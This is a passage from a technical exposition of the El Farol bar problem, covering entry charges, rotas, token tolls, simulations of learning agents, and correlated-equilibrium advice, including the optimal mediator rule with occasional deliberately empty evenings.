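A bar owner might find the right charge without any mayor. As Salant and Seegert (2014) recount in *Private Access Fees and Congestion*, the economist Frank Knight showed that a private toll-setter produces the efficient split of traffic if the alternative road cannot get congested. Home cannot get congested, so the result carries over to the bar. When a share x comes, the owner can charge at most 1 − f(x), so revenue per head of population is x·(1 − f(x)), the same quantity the planner maximises. An owner who has no running costs and wants to maximise revenue therefore aims for y*. The owner keeps the entire gain, and the customers are no better off than at home.

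Polenakis and colleagues argue that a bar that sets its own price and has market power may charge too much and keep attendance below the efficient level. But their customers are all alike, and if such customers know what to expect, the bar has no reason to do this, as Knight's argument shows. It would do so only if customers differed, its price were limited, or both sides made mistakes while learning. Polenakis and colleagues define this game but do not simulate it, and they acknowledge that they assume convergence without proving it and have not tested the model on real data.

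A sequel, *AI-Farol* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), does report simulations. They paired four kinds of customer, in groups of ten, with four kinds of bar, and each pairing ran ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Some customers averaged recent attendance, while others used learning algorithms. One bar kept its price at 10, two forecast demand, and one learned its pricing policy by trial and error.

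Welfare in these simulations is the customers' surplus plus the bar's profit, so subtracting profit shows how the customers fared. The most profitable pairing was the fixed-price bar with customers who only averaged past attendance, and who came in the same numbers whatever the bar charged. The bar earned 54.6 per round, but welfare was 34.1, so the customers together lost about 20. Welfare was highest, at 42.1, when the trial-and-error bar was paired with *no-regret learners*, who give more weight to whichever attendance rule has performed best. The bar's profit was 49.0, so these customers together lost about 7 per round. Welfare was almost as high, at 41.5, when a demand-forecasting bar was paired with customers who updated their beliefs about one another, but that bar's profit was only 8.7, so the customers together gained about 33 per round.

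With a fixed price, attendance by the no-regret learners fell from 4.7 after 10 rounds to 0.1 after 1,000, and the bar ran at a small loss.

These simulations test, on a small scale, whether learning bars can attract a crowd. Several pairings were still changing after 1,000 rounds, and ten runs are few given how much some of the results varied. Polenakis and colleagues also leave open how close the learned prices come to the best possible ones, so the simulations don't show whether such a bar finds y*.

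### Who stays home?

The optimum fixes how many people go but not who goes, so at the dance hall it can be any 800 of the 900. In a single week this is hard on the 100 who stay home, who each have a cost of 1 while everyone else has a cost of 0. At the pub, most people stay home, about 562 of 900.

One fair method is a weekly draw for exactly 800 tickets. In a small town, this works much better than having each person decide independently at random, with the same probability of going. Attendance would then vary by about ten people from week to week, and since one guest too many does more harm than one too few, the town should aim for about 795. Even then, the total harm would be about 135, compared with 100 for the draw. In a very large population, the difference disappears.

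Taking turns is fair and doesn't rely on chance. At the dance hall, each person would stay home one week in nine, and at the pub each person would go three weeks in eight. Each person's average cost would then equal the optimal cost. Hartman notes that such a rota leaves every driver better off than in equilibrium but doesn't enforce itself, because anyone whose turn it is to take the highway would do better on the bridge.

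Berliant (2020), in *Daily Commuting*, replies that commuters face the same choice every day. By the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain an efficient pattern without a toll, because the others can punish anyone who breaks it. Berliant presents this as a challenge to congestion pricing. The same theorem allows many inefficient patterns too, so it shows that a rota could last but gives no reason to expect one. In a large town, one extra guest doesn't visibly change the crowd, so enforcing a rota would also require someone to check names at the door.

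If someone is checking names anyway, tokens could replace money. Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economy for Fair and Efficient Dynamic Resource Allocation in Congestion Games*, argue that ordinary charges favour the wealthy. They derive tolls, set in whole numbers of tokens, that provably steer a population towards an efficient and fair allocation from any starting point. Their theorem covers congestion, so it may not hold for a bar that can also be too empty.

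Turn-taking can emerge without a planner. Chen and Gostoli (2013), in *Coordination in the El Farol Bar problem*, simulated 100 people and a bar with room for 60. Each person could see what four neighbours had done the week before and followed a rule based on it, sometimes copying a more successful neighbour's rule or changing their own at random. All 1,000 runs on each of two networks, a grid and a circle, ended with exactly 60 people at the bar every week. Everyone went equally often in 18 per cent of the runs on the grid and 2 per cent of those on the circle. More often, 60 people always went and 40 never did, which is the result Whitehead's learners reach.

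Chen and Gostoli then changed their model so that some people were dissatisfied if they went less than 60 per cent of the time. With 10 such people among the 100, equal attendance became the most likely result, and with 20 it happened in every run. In a typical equal outcome, everyone copies what a particular neighbour did last week, so bands of guests move across the grid and each person goes six weeks out of ten.

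This turn-taking lasts because the bar has a sharp capacity limit. Nobody at home would gain by becoming the 61st guest, and the simulation counts staying home that week as the right decision. At pub B's optimum, by contrast, a person whose turn it is to stay home could cut her cost from 1 to 0.25 by going anyway.

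## When can advice that nobody has to follow lower the cost?

An entry charge changes what an evening costs, and a rota works only if someone enforces it at the door. A mediator only gives advice. The mediator draws a plan for the evening at random and privately tells each player to go or to stay home, and each player then decides what to do. The players know how likely each plan is but not which one was drawn. If every player does best by following the advice as long as the others follow it, game theorists call the rule for giving advice a *correlated equilibrium*.

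The idea comes from Robert Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). Forges and Ray (2024), in a fiftieth-anniversary review with the same title, note that the article was mainly about players who base their choices on events such as horse races, whose odds they may disagree about. It had no explicit mediator. In one example, chance picks A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether the result was A, and the other only whether it was C. By acting on this information, each player gets an average payoff of 5, compared with 14/3 in the best Nash equilibrium. A mediator who only recommends actions can reproduce the result of any such scheme, so it is enough to study advice.

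### What a player learns from private advice

*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) uses a smaller version of Aumann's example. Two players each choose to insist or to yield, and the table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Other player yields | Other player insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 | 1 |
| Insist | 5 | 0 |

In both pure equilibria, one player insists and the other yields, for a total of 6. In the mixed equilibrium, each player decides by tossing a fair coin, and the expected total is 5. The total is highest, at 8, when both yield, but then either player could gain 1 by insisting.

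Now a mediator draws one of three plans with equal probability: both yield, only the first player insists, or only the second does. The mediator tells each player only her own part. A player who hears "insist" knows that the other has heard "yield". Insisting gives her 5 and yielding would give her 4, so she obeys. A player who hears "yield" knows only that the plan is not the one in which she insists, so the other player is equally likely to yield or to insist. Yielding then gives her an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and insisting gives her (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so she has no reason to disobey. The average total is (8 + 6 + 6)/3 = 20/3, more than any Nash equilibrium gives.

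The advice has to be private. If the player who hears "yield" also learned that the other was going to yield, she would insist.

If both players are willing to follow the mediator's advice, their total payoff can average at most 20/3. Let r be the probability that the mediator tells both to yield. A player who is told to yield but insists gains 1 if the other yields and loses 1 if the other insists. She therefore obeys only if the probability that the mediator tells her to yield and the other to insist is at least r. The same condition applies to the other player. These two probabilities and r add up to at most 1, so r is at most 1/3. The total payoff is 8 when both yield and at most 6 otherwise, so its average is at most 6 + 2r, which is at most 20/3.

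Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave the concept a second justification. If all players start from the same probabilities, and each does what is best given the private information they then receive, their choices form a correlated equilibrium, whether or not anyone has given advice. Zambrano could therefore find one in Arthur's simulation, which has no mediator.

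### Two ratios

Ashlagi and colleagues introduced two measures of what advice achieves. The *mediation value* (MV) compares the best advice with the best Nash equilibrium, and the *enforcement value* (EV) compares the social optimum with the best advice. In the example above, MV is (20/3)/6 = 10/9 and EV is 8/(20/3) = 6/5.

Those ratios use payoffs, where more is better. Mitsche and colleagues use costs, so they turn the fractions over:

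MV = social cost of the best Nash equilibrium ÷ social cost of the best advice

EV = social cost of the best advice ÷ social optimum

The MV and EV are both at least 1, because a mediator can always recommend a Nash equilibrium and a planner can always dictate whatever a mediator would recommend. If the MV is 1, advice can't lower the cost, and if the EV is 1, compulsion couldn't lower it any further than advice can.

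Ashlagi and colleagues warn that a result about payoffs need not hold for costs, because converting payoffs to costs shifts the numbers as well as changing their sign. If a player's cost in the two-person example is 5 minus her payoff, the total cost is 4 in the best Nash equilibrium, 10/3 with the best advice and 2 at the optimum. MV then rises from 10/9 to 6/5 and EV from 6/5 to 5/3, although the game and the advice have not changed.

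MV times EV equals the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. This ratio is 9 at dance hall A and about 1.39 at pub B. No mediator can lower the best equilibrium's cost by a larger factor, and the question is how much of that reduction advice can achieve.

### Advice as a lottery over crowds

In the large-population model, a plan is just a share x of the population to send to the bar. The mediator draws x from a known lottery, picks that share of the players at random, and tells them to go. Everyone else hears "stay". Write

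Δ(x) = 1 − f(x)

for what a guest saves by going when a share x goes. It is negative if the evening is worse than staying at home.

A player's own advice tells her something about x. She is more likely to hear "go" on evenings when the mediator sends many people, so hearing it makes large crowds more likely in her eyes. By Bayes' rule, she weights each possible crowd by x. Her expected saving from going is E[x·Δ(x)]/E[x], where E is the average over the lottery. A player who hears "stay" weights each crowd by 1 − x, which makes small crowds more likely. The denominators are positive whenever both kinds of advice occur, so the *obedience conditions* are

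E[x·Δ(x)] ≥ 0 for those who hear "go", and

E[(1 − x)·Δ(x)] ≤ 0 for those who hear "stay".

The quantity in the upper line is also what the town cares about. When a share x goes, the average cost per player is 1 − x·Δ(x), so the lottery saves

W = E[x·Δ(x)]

per player compared with everyone staying home. The people who hear "go" will therefore obey any advice that leaves the town no worse off than an empty bar would.

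The difficulty is getting people who hear "stay" to obey. Multiplying out their condition gives E[Δ] ≤ W, which means that a player who ignored the advice and always went must save no more on average than she would by obeying. Sending the optimal share every evening breaks this condition at both example bars. At dance hall A, going saves 1 on every evening, while obeying saves only 8/9 on average. At pub B, the figures are 0.75 and 0.28.

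### No gain when an empty bar is no worse than home

Mitsche and colleagues state that when c is at most 1, so that going to an empty bar is no worse than staying home, the best advice is just the best Nash equilibrium. Their paper omits the proof for lack of space, but a short argument is enough to show this.

If c is at most 1, going is never worse than staying home for any crowd up to the break-even crowd b, and it is always worse beyond b. So x − b and Δ(x) never have the same sign, and

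(x − b)·Δ(x) ≤ 0 for every x.

Averaging over the lottery gives W ≤ b·E[Δ]. The people who hear "stay" obey only if E[Δ] ≤ W. Together,

W ≤ b·E[Δ] ≤ b·W.

If b is below 1, a positive W could not satisfy W ≤ b·W. So advice saves nothing, and the cost per player stays at 1, as in every Nash equilibrium of such a bar. If b is 1 or more, going is never worse than staying home for any crowd the town can produce. When c is below 1, the condition for those who hear "stay" can then hold only if nobody hears it, apart from a tie when b is exactly 1. Everyone goes, which is also the best equilibrium. (At c = 1 the mediator could also leave the bar empty on some evenings, but this gains nothing.)

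The pub with c = 0.5, s1 = 2 and s2 = 2 has the same break-even crowd (0.75) and optimum (0.375) as pub B. Sending 0.375 of the town every evening fails at both pubs, because the people told to stay home would go too. To deter them, the mediator needs some evenings on which going uninvited is a mistake. Those evenings must be overcrowded, because going to an empty pub costs only 0.5. Suppose the mediator sends 0.9 of the town on half the evenings, when going costs 1.3, and 0.375 on the rest. Only 10 per cent of the town hears "stay" on the crowded evenings, compared with 62.5 per cent on the pleasant ones. A player who hears "stay" can therefore be 86 per cent sure that the evening is pleasant, and expects going to cost her about 0.39.

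People advised to stay home would obey only if at least 94 per cent of evenings were crowded. But then those advised to go would expect a cost of about 1.27, so they would stay home too.

### Which costs leave room for advice

The proof uses very little about the V, only that going is no worse than staying home when the crowd is below a certain size and no better when it is above that size. A road that only gets slower with traffic also has this property if the alternative always takes the same time.

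More general theorems exist for roads. Díaz, Mitsche and colleagues proved in *Fear in Mediation* that a mediator cannot lower the total cost in a class of large congestion games, roughly those in which an option's cost never falls as more people choose it. Their key step is the same inference from advice. A person is more likely to be told to use an option when many others are told the same, so an option's average cost when someone is told to use it is at least as high as its average cost overall.

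Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Information Design in Large Anonymous Games*, extended this to every large-population game with a *convex potential*. A potential is a single function whose slopes are the costs of the various options. In the bar game, its slope as attendance grows is f(x) − 1, the cost of going minus the cost of staying, so it is convex if the cost of going never falls as the crowd grows. In games with a convex potential, every correlated equilibrium is a lottery over ordinary equilibria, all of which have the same costs. The theorem covers road networks with many routes. It also holds whatever the mediator's goal, so a mediator who wanted a quiet bar for its own sake would do no better than one who wanted to lower the total cost. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) repeats the result for traffic, where it implies that one evening's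 advice alone cannot lower drivers' total cost.

The potential of a V-shaped bar is never convex, because the cost of going always falls at first as attendance rises. So the theorem of Koessler and colleagues does not apply to the V, even when c is at most 1. The argument above covers that case, but only for a choice between two options, one of which has a fixed cost.

When c exceeds 1, the argument fails if the share of people who go is below the tipping point (c − 1)/s1. Going is then worse than staying home even though the crowd is smaller than b, so x − b and Δ(x) are both negative and their product is positive. The mediator can therefore deter people from going uninvited by telling everyone to stay on some evenings. The town's saving on such an evening is zero, so it subtracts nothing from W. But anyone who went anyway would sit in an empty room at a cost of c, and everyone who hears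 "stay" has to allow for that possibility.

Díaz and colleagues gave an example, which Koessler and colleagues restate with all costs doubled. In the doubled version c = 2, s1 = 4 and s2 = 4. The bar is perfect when half the town goes, and every equilibrium costs 1 per player. With probability 1/3 the mediator tells everyone to stay, and with probability 2/3 the mediator sends half the town. A player who hears "go" knows that the bar will be perfect. A player who hears "stay" thinks as follows:

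- The whole town hears "stay" on a third of evenings.
- Half the town hears "stay" on the other two thirds, which also comes to a third overall.
- So the bar is equally likely to be empty, at a cost of 2, or perfect, at a cost of 0. Going costs 1 on average, the same as staying home.

Everyone obeys, and the average cost is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Díaz and colleagues show that no advice can do better at this bar. They call the empty evening "fear inducing", since its only purpose is to make people obey on the other evenings. MV is 3/2, and since the optimum is 1/2, EV is 4/3. The best rule for any bar with c above 1 has much the same form, except where the best rule is to send everyone.

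### Advice for two or three people

The proof for c at most 1 also assumes that one more guest does not change the crowd, which is false in a small group.

With two players, advice still gains nothing if company never makes a place better. Ashlagi and colleagues prove this for any number of places. Either one place is the best choice whatever the other player does, and both go there, or the players split up between the two best places, which is an equilibrium and gives the highest possible total. The result does not apply to Aumann's example, where yielding is worth 1 alone and 4 together. For two players with two options each and any nonnegative payoffs, Ashlagi and colleagues show that MV is at most 4/3.

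Even when MV is 1, the players can end up far below the best possible total. Suppose that the bar is worth 10 to a lone guest and 1.1 to each of two guests, and that staying home is worth 1. Both players go whatever the mediator advises, for a total of 2.2. If only one went, the total would be 11, so EV is 5. EV grows without limit as the value of having the bar to oneself rises.

With three players, advice can help. Ashlagi and colleagues give an example that can be read as a small bar problem. An evening at the bar is worth 24 to a lone guest, 12 to each of two guests and nothing to each of three, while an evening at home is worth 8. In the pure equilibria, two people go. Either of them would drop from 12 to 8 by staying home, and the third would drop from 8 to 0 by going. The total value to all three people is 32. It would be 40 if only one person went, but then either of the others could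 gain 4 by joining. The equilibria in which people randomise do not raise the expected total above 32. It is again 32 if one person always goes and the others each go with probability 1/3, and 24 if all three go with probability 2/3.

The mediator tosses a coin to decide between one guest and two, then picks the guests at random. A player told to go has a 1/3 chance of being alone and a 2/3 chance of having company, because she is twice as likely to be picked when there are two guests. Going is worth 16 to her on average, compared with 8 for staying home. For a player told to stay, there is a 2/3 chance that one of the others is going and a 1/3 chance that both are. If she joined them, she would get 12 or 0, which averages 8, the same as staying home. So everyone obeys, and the average total is (40 + 32)/2 = 36.

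Ashlagi and colleagues conclude that MV is at least 36/32 = 9/8, and for this game it is exactly 9/8. On a one-guest evening, each of the two people advised to stay home would gain 4 by going, while on a two-guest evening the one person advised to stay home would lose 8 by going. One-guest evenings therefore cannot be more frequent than two-guest evenings, or someone advised to stay home would do better on average by ignoring the advice.

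This bar's payoffs can be rewritten as a V-shaped cost. If a payoff of 24 counts as a cost of 0 and costs are scaled so that staying home costs 1, then going costs 0 for a lone guest, 0.75 for each of two and 1.5 for each of three. A V with c = 0.5, s1 = 1.5 and s2 = 2.25 passes through these points. In a large population, advice cannot reduce the cost, by the result for c at most 1. With three people, advice reduces the total cost from 2.5 to 2.25, and the lowest possible total is 2. A player in a group of three who goes when advised to stay home noticeably raises her own cost by adding to the crowd, which deters her. This deterrent is absent in a large population because one more guest barely changes the crowding.

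The deterrent weakens quickly as the group grows. In a town of n people, someone who goes uninvited adds 1/n to the crowd and at most s2/n to her own cost. The condition for those who hear "stay" then loosens from E[Δ] ≤ W to E[Δ] ≤ W + s2/n. Combined with W ≤ b·E[Δ], this gives

W ≤ b·s2/((1 − b)·n), if b is below 1.

For the bar just described, advice can lower each person's cost by at most 7.875/n. In a town of 900 people, that is less than one hundredth of the cost of an evening at home. Koessler and colleagues prove that in games with a convex potential, the gain from advice likewise shrinks to zero as each player's influence does.

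### How large can the gain be in a small group?

For three players and two places, Ashlagi and colleagues prove that MV has no upper limit, even if neither place ever improves as more people come. In their example both places can get crowded, but a bar and a home of fixed value are enough. Let home be worth 1, and let the bar be worth 1,000,000 to a lone guest, 2 to each of two guests and 0.9999 to each of three. In the best Nash equilibrium two people go, for a total of 5. Suppose the mediator sends two people on 20,000 evenings out of 20,001 and one person on the remaining evening, always choosing them at random. Someone told to stay home doesn't know which kind of evening it is. If she went anyway, she would usually lose 0.0001, and about one time in 10,000 she would gain 1. On average she would gain nothing by going, so she stays. The average total is about 55, eleven times the equilibrium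 total.

The size of that ratio depends on counting payoffs from zero. If a player's cost is instead defined as 1,000,000 minus her payoff, the same advice lowers the total cost from 2,999,995 to about 2,999,945, and MV is barely above 1. So an unlimited MV in payoffs doesn't show that advice can cut costs by a large factor.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that if payoffs fall in a straight line as a place fills up, MV is at most (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, for two places and any number of players. Their best example is the three-person bar with payoffs of 24, 12 and 0, where MV is 1.125, so the true maximum could be anywhere from 1.125 to 1.618.

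For games with linear costs, Mitsche and colleagues infer a much lower limit from work by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias: MV is at most 1.015. But this figure seems to come from dividing one worst case over all such games, 1.6, by another, 1.577, and that quotient does not limit MV in any particular game. The three-person bar is a counterexample if going costs 3, 6 or 9 with one, two or three guests, and staying home costs 7. Every comparison between going and staying then comes out as before. The best equilibrium costs 19 in total and the best advice 18, so MV is about 1.056.

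### Better than which equilibrium?

MV compares advice with the best Nash equilibrium, a choice Ashlagi and colleagues call "a matter of taste". At the step bar, this comparison does not show most of what a mediator can do.

Suppose again that the step bar has room for 60 of 100 people, an uncrowded evening costs nothing, and staying home costs 1. Each week the mediator draws 60 names at random and tells those people to go. Every such list is one of the pure equilibria, so everyone strictly prefers to obey, and the social cost is 40, the lowest possible. As Aumann notes in the 1987 paper, any lottery over Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. The mediator can even make the list public, because nobody who read it would want to go against the advice.

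MV is 1 here because the best Nash equilibrium also costs 40. But without a mediator, the players cannot agree on which 60 should go. The equilibrium in which they all go with the same probability costs 100, so advice reduces that cost by a factor of 2.5. Advice is also fairer than a fixed group of regulars, because everyone has the same 60 per cent chance of going each week and the same average cost of 0.4.

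*Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows that this weakness of randomising is general. Leaving aside finely balanced payoffs, advice can improve on any Nash equilibrium in which at least three players randomise. When each player has two options, the main idea is to count the combinations of choices that a rule for giving advice uses. With n players there are 2n obedience conditions. If a goal has a single best rule, a standard result on linear programming implies that the rule needs at most 2n + 1 combinations. When all n players randomise independently, all 2ⁿ combinations can occur. For 100 players that is about 10³⁰ combinations, compared with a limit of 201. Independent randomising is therefore never the single best rule, and for any such goal some other rule does better or ties with it.

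Rudov and colleagues show that if the game treats all players alike, as the bar game does, the improved advice can too. Each pure equilibrium is the best possible rule for some goal, so advice cannot improve on it for that goal. However, the goal may have nothing to do with total cost. At the three-person bar, two guests and one person at home form a pure equilibrium, yet advice raises the total payoff from 32 to 36.

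The choice of baseline matters less in the large-population model of a V-shaped bar. At dance hall A and pub B, all equilibria cost the same, so MV does not depend on which one the town would otherwise have reached. The baseline does matter when f(1) is below 1 and c is at least 1, because a full bar and an empty one are then both equilibria, and the full one costs less. A mediator who only persuades everyone to go would have an MV of 1, even if the town had always stayed at home and going lowered its cost.

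## What is the best advice when an empty bar is also bad?

Going to dance hall A when it is empty carries a penalty of 2, twice the penalty for staying home. The mediator's best rule is to tell everyone to stay home on one evening in ten, drawn at random, and to send 800 of the 900 townspeople to the hall on the other nine, picking the 800 afresh each time.

Suppose that over ten evenings the draw matches its expected frequencies exactly, so the hall is empty on one evening and has its ideal crowd on the other nine. On the empty evening, 900 people hear "stay". On each of the other nine, 100 people hear it, which also makes 900 in total. A person who hears "stay" therefore thinks the hall is equally likely to be empty or to have its ideal crowd. If she goes, she loses 2 in the first case and nothing in the second. Her average loss is 1, the same as if she stays home, so she has no reason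 to disobey. A person who hears "go" knows that the hall will have its ideal crowd and that she will lose nothing by going.

Each person stays home on two evenings out of ten on average, so the social cost is 0.2 per player, compared with 1 without advice and 1/9 at the social optimum. Advice lowers the cost by a factor of 5 (the MV), and compulsion could lower it by a further factor of 1.8 (the EV). The remaining gap comes entirely from the empty evenings, since on every other evening the mediator does what a planner would do.

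The mediator cannot make empty evenings rarer. If only one evening in twenty were empty, a person told to stay home would put the chance of an empty bar at 32 per cent and expect a cost of 0.64 from going. She would go, and so would everyone else told to stay. If empty evenings were more frequent, people would still follow the advice, but good evenings would be wasted. With one empty evening in five, the cost would be 0.29.

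### The general rule

Mitsche and colleagues prove that the best advice has this form at every V-shaped bar with c above 1, apart from bars where it is best to send everyone. With probability p the mediator tells everyone to stay. Otherwise the mediator tells a share x* of the players to go. To find x*, first calculate

λ = c·(1/s1 + 1/s2) − √[c·(1/s1 + 1/s2)·(c − 1)/s2].

Then

- x* = c/s1 if λ is below c/s1,
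- x* = λ if λ is at least c/s1 and below 1,
- x* = 1 if λ is 1 or more.

The probability of an empty evening is

p = (1 − x*)(1 − f(x*)) / [(1 − x*)(1 − f(x*)) + c − 1],

and the social cost per player is

p + (1 − p)·(x*·f(x*) + 1 − x*).

For the dance hall, λ is 0.759, which is below the ideal crowd of 8/9 (about 0.889), so x* is 8/9. The cost of going is then 0, and p is (1/9)/(1/9 + 1), or 1/10.

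The two limits on x* keep the mediator from sending fewer people than the ideal crowd or more people than there are. If x* is 1, nobody is left at home who might be tempted to go, so p is 0 and the mediator sends everyone every evening. Mitsche and colleagues show that this happens only at bars where f(1) is below 1. Everyone going is then also the best Nash equilibrium, so the mediator's advice does not improve on it.

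The formula for p is easier to read as the odds of an empty evening:

p/(1 − p) = (1 − x*)·Δ(x*)/(c − 1),

where Δ(x) = 1 − f(x) is again what a guest saves by going. The top of the fraction is the share of people who hear "stay" on an open evening, times what each of them would save by going anyway. The bottom is what a person would lose by going to an empty bar. Empty evenings therefore have to be frequent if the mediator leaves many people out, if those people miss a very good evening, or if an empty bar is only slightly worse than home. For any given crowd that leaves some people out of a good evening, p approaches 1 as c falls towards 1. This fits the earlier result that advice gains nothing when c is 1 or less.

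The formulas also reproduce the rule that Díaz and colleagues found for their example, a bar with c = 2 and both slopes equal to 4. There λ is exactly 0.5, which is the ideal crowd, and p is 1/3.

### Why some evenings have to be empty

Two quantities describe what each crowd contributes to a rule. The *saving*, x·Δ(x), is what the town gains that evening compared with everyone staying home. The *temptation*, (1 − x)·Δ(x), is what the people who hear "stay" would gain, per head of population, if each of them went anyway. The obedience condition for people who hear "stay" is that the temptation, averaged over the lottery, is at most zero.

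On every evening that is pleasant for the guests, the temptation is positive unless the whole town goes. The mediator has to offset this temptation with evenings when the bar is too empty or too full. The figures for pub B show how much these two kinds of deterrent differ.

| Share who go at pub B | Saving | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.375 (social optimum) | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
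| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Overcrowding is as weak a deterrent here as at the pub with c = 0.5, and it leaves 90 per cent of the town worse off than at home. An empty pub deters everyone and leaves nobody worse off than at home. The mediator needs about one empty evening, or about 31 overcrowded ones, to offset two evenings with the optimal crowd.

The possibility of an empty evening deters people who hear "stay" from going only if they cannot tell which evenings are empty. Suppose the dance hall closed every tenth evening and announced the dates. On the other nine evenings, everyone who heard "stay" would know the hall was open and would go. The town would lose one good evening in ten without deterring anyone on the other nine.

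Díaz and colleagues developed this technique after studying games in which fear of a few malicious players makes everyone else behave better. They wanted to create that fear without the malicious players. In their main example, the players sit on a large square grid, and each can either pay 1 to be inoculated against a virus or risk an infection that costs much more. The virus starts at a random player and spreads between neighbours who are not inoculated. Without a mediator, too few players inoculate. The mediator usually asks a small share of them to inoculate, in lines that cut the grid into small blocks. Very occasionally, it asks about half the players, in a pattern that leaves all the others connected, so that one infection can reach them all.

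A player told to inoculate cannot tell which plan the mediator has drawn, but many more players get that advice under the dangerous plan. This makes her consider the dangerous plan more likely than before, so she obeys. As the grid grows, the probability of the dangerous plan can shrink towards zero, while the total cost stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

The same inference works at the dance hall, where hearing "stay" raises the chance of an empty evening from 10 to 50 per cent. But a bigger town does not let the mediator make empty evenings rarer, because one ninth of the town has to stay home on a good evening, whatever its size. On the grid, by contrast, the share of players who have to inoculate under the good plan shrinks as the grid grows.

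### Reducing any rule to two crowds

No more complicated rule does better than the form given above, though the argument so far shows only that empty evenings work. The full version of the paper by Mitsche and colleagues proves this by showing how to improve every rule that does not have that form, such as one that draws from a dozen different crowd sizes or sends a few people to an otherwise empty bar.

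The proof works by swapping one crowd in the mediator's lottery for another, with the same probability. If the swap raises the saving without raising the temptation, the town is better off and the people who hear "stay" still obey. The people who hear "go" also obey, since their condition requires only that the average saving is not negative. The table shows three such swaps at pub B.

| Change | Saving before | Saving after | Temptation before | Temptation after |
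|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody instead of 0.05 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.57 | −1 |
| Send 0.45 instead of 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Always send 0.45 instead of 0.3 or 0.6 with equal odds | 0.225 | 0.27 | 0.375 | 0.33 |

Crowds at which going costs exactly 1 have zero saving and zero temptation, so the mediator can drop them and use the other crowds more often, in the same proportions. This change increases the rule's saving if it was saving anything before.

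When the crowd is below the tipping point (c − 1)/s1, the bar is so empty that guests would rather be at home. Sending nobody spares those guests. It also gives people told to "stay" a stronger reason to obey, because an entirely empty bar is worse than a nearly empty one and more people hear "stay". So a rule that sometimes sends a few people to a nearly empty bar can always be improved by sending nobody in those cases.

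Crowds between the tipping point and the ideal crowd are pleasant but smaller than they need to be. The V has two sides, so there is usually a larger crowd on the other side at which going costs the same. At pub B, going costs 0.4 with either 20 or 45 per cent of the town there. If the mediator sends the larger crowd, each guest is as well off as before, more people are guests, and fewer people are at home wishing they had gone. At some bars with f(1) below 1, the right side of the V doesn't rise high enough to match the smaller crowd's cost. The mediator can then send everyone, which makes each guest better off and leaves nobody at home who might be tempted to go.

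All crowds other than zero are now at least as large as the ideal one. If two of them are left, the mediator can merge them into their average, weighted by how often each occurs. Above the ideal crowd, what each guest saves falls in a straight line, so Δ at the average crowd equals the average of the two values of Δ. The town's saving, s2·x·(b − x), forms an arch, which lies above the straight line between any two of its points. So the saving at the average crowd is larger than the average of the two savings. The temptation is Δ minus the saving, so it falls by as much as the saving rises. In the last row of the table, both change by 0.045.

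When attendance varies, more guests get the worse experience because more people are there on crowded evenings than on quiet ones. A steady crowd avoids this. The merging step also removes overcrowded evenings. If the pub's mediator alternated between crowds of 0.4 and 0.9, hoping that the fuller evenings would deter people, the average saving would be 0.005. Sending 0.65 every time would raise the average saving to 0.13 and reduce the temptation from 0.195 to 0.07.

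After these changes, the mediator uses at most two crowd sizes, zero and some x that is at least the ideal. If the mediator never uses zero, the same share is sent every evening, and people obey only if that share is already a Nash equilibrium. A mediator therefore needs both crowd sizes to improve on the equilibria.

### Choosing how often and how many

With two crowds left, people who hear "stay" obey if

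(1 − p)·(1 − x)·Δ(x) ≤ p·(c − 1).

An empty evening saves nothing, while an open one saves x·Δ(x), so the mediator wants the smallest p that satisfies this condition. That is the p in the theorem. Substituting it into the average saving, (1 − p)·x·Δ(x), gives a function of x alone:

g(x) = (c − 1)·x·Δ(x) / [c − 1 + (1 − x)·Δ(x)].

The remaining task is to find the x that makes g as large as possible. Differentiating g and cancelling terms shows that g rises when

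Δ(x)² + (c − 1)·(Δ(x) − s2·x)

is positive, and falls when it is negative. Above the ideal crowd Δ(x) is s2·(b − x). Writing k for (c − 1)/s2 and setting the expression to zero gives the quadratic equation

x² − 2(b + k)·x + b·(b + k) = 0,

with solutions b + k ± √[k·(b + k)]. The larger solution exceeds b, so the bar would be worse than home. The smaller solution is λ, since b + k equals c/s1 + c/s2. The saving rises until the crowd reaches λ and then falls. If λ lies outside the range from c/s1 to 1, the best choice is the end of the range nearest to it, which gives the two limits in the theorem.

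The calculation also covers the equilibrium in which everybody goes. Setting x to 1 makes p equal to 0 and g equal to 1 − f(1), which is what the town saves in that equilibrium. So the mediator's best rule is never worse than having everybody go.

### The advice at pub B

Pub B has c = 2, s1 = 8 and s2 = 2, so

λ = 2 × (0.125 + 0.5) − √[2 × (0.125 + 0.5) × 1/2] = 1.25 − √0.625 ≈ 0.459.

This value lies between 0.25, the ideal crowd, and 1, the whole town, so x* is 0.459, or about 413 of the town's 900 people. Each guest's cost is then 0.419. The mediator leaves the pub empty with probability p = 0.239, or almost one evening in four.

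The social cost is 0.797, compared with 1 in every equilibrium and 0.719 at the optimum, so the MV is about 1.25 and the EV about 1.11. Both advice and compulsion lower the social cost much less here than at the dance hall, because the pub has room for far fewer people.

The next table shows what happens if the pub's mediator sends other crowds, each time with the fewest empty evenings that keep people obedient.

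| Share sent on open evenings | Share of evenings that must be empty | Cost per player on open evenings | Average cost per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (ideal crowd) | 0.429 | 0.750 | 0.857 |
| 0.375 (social optimum) | 0.319 | 0.719 | 0.809 |
| 0.459 (best advice) | 0.239 | 0.733 | 0.797 |
| 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.780 | 0.814 |
| 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.870 | 0.879 |
| 0.75 (break-even crowd) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

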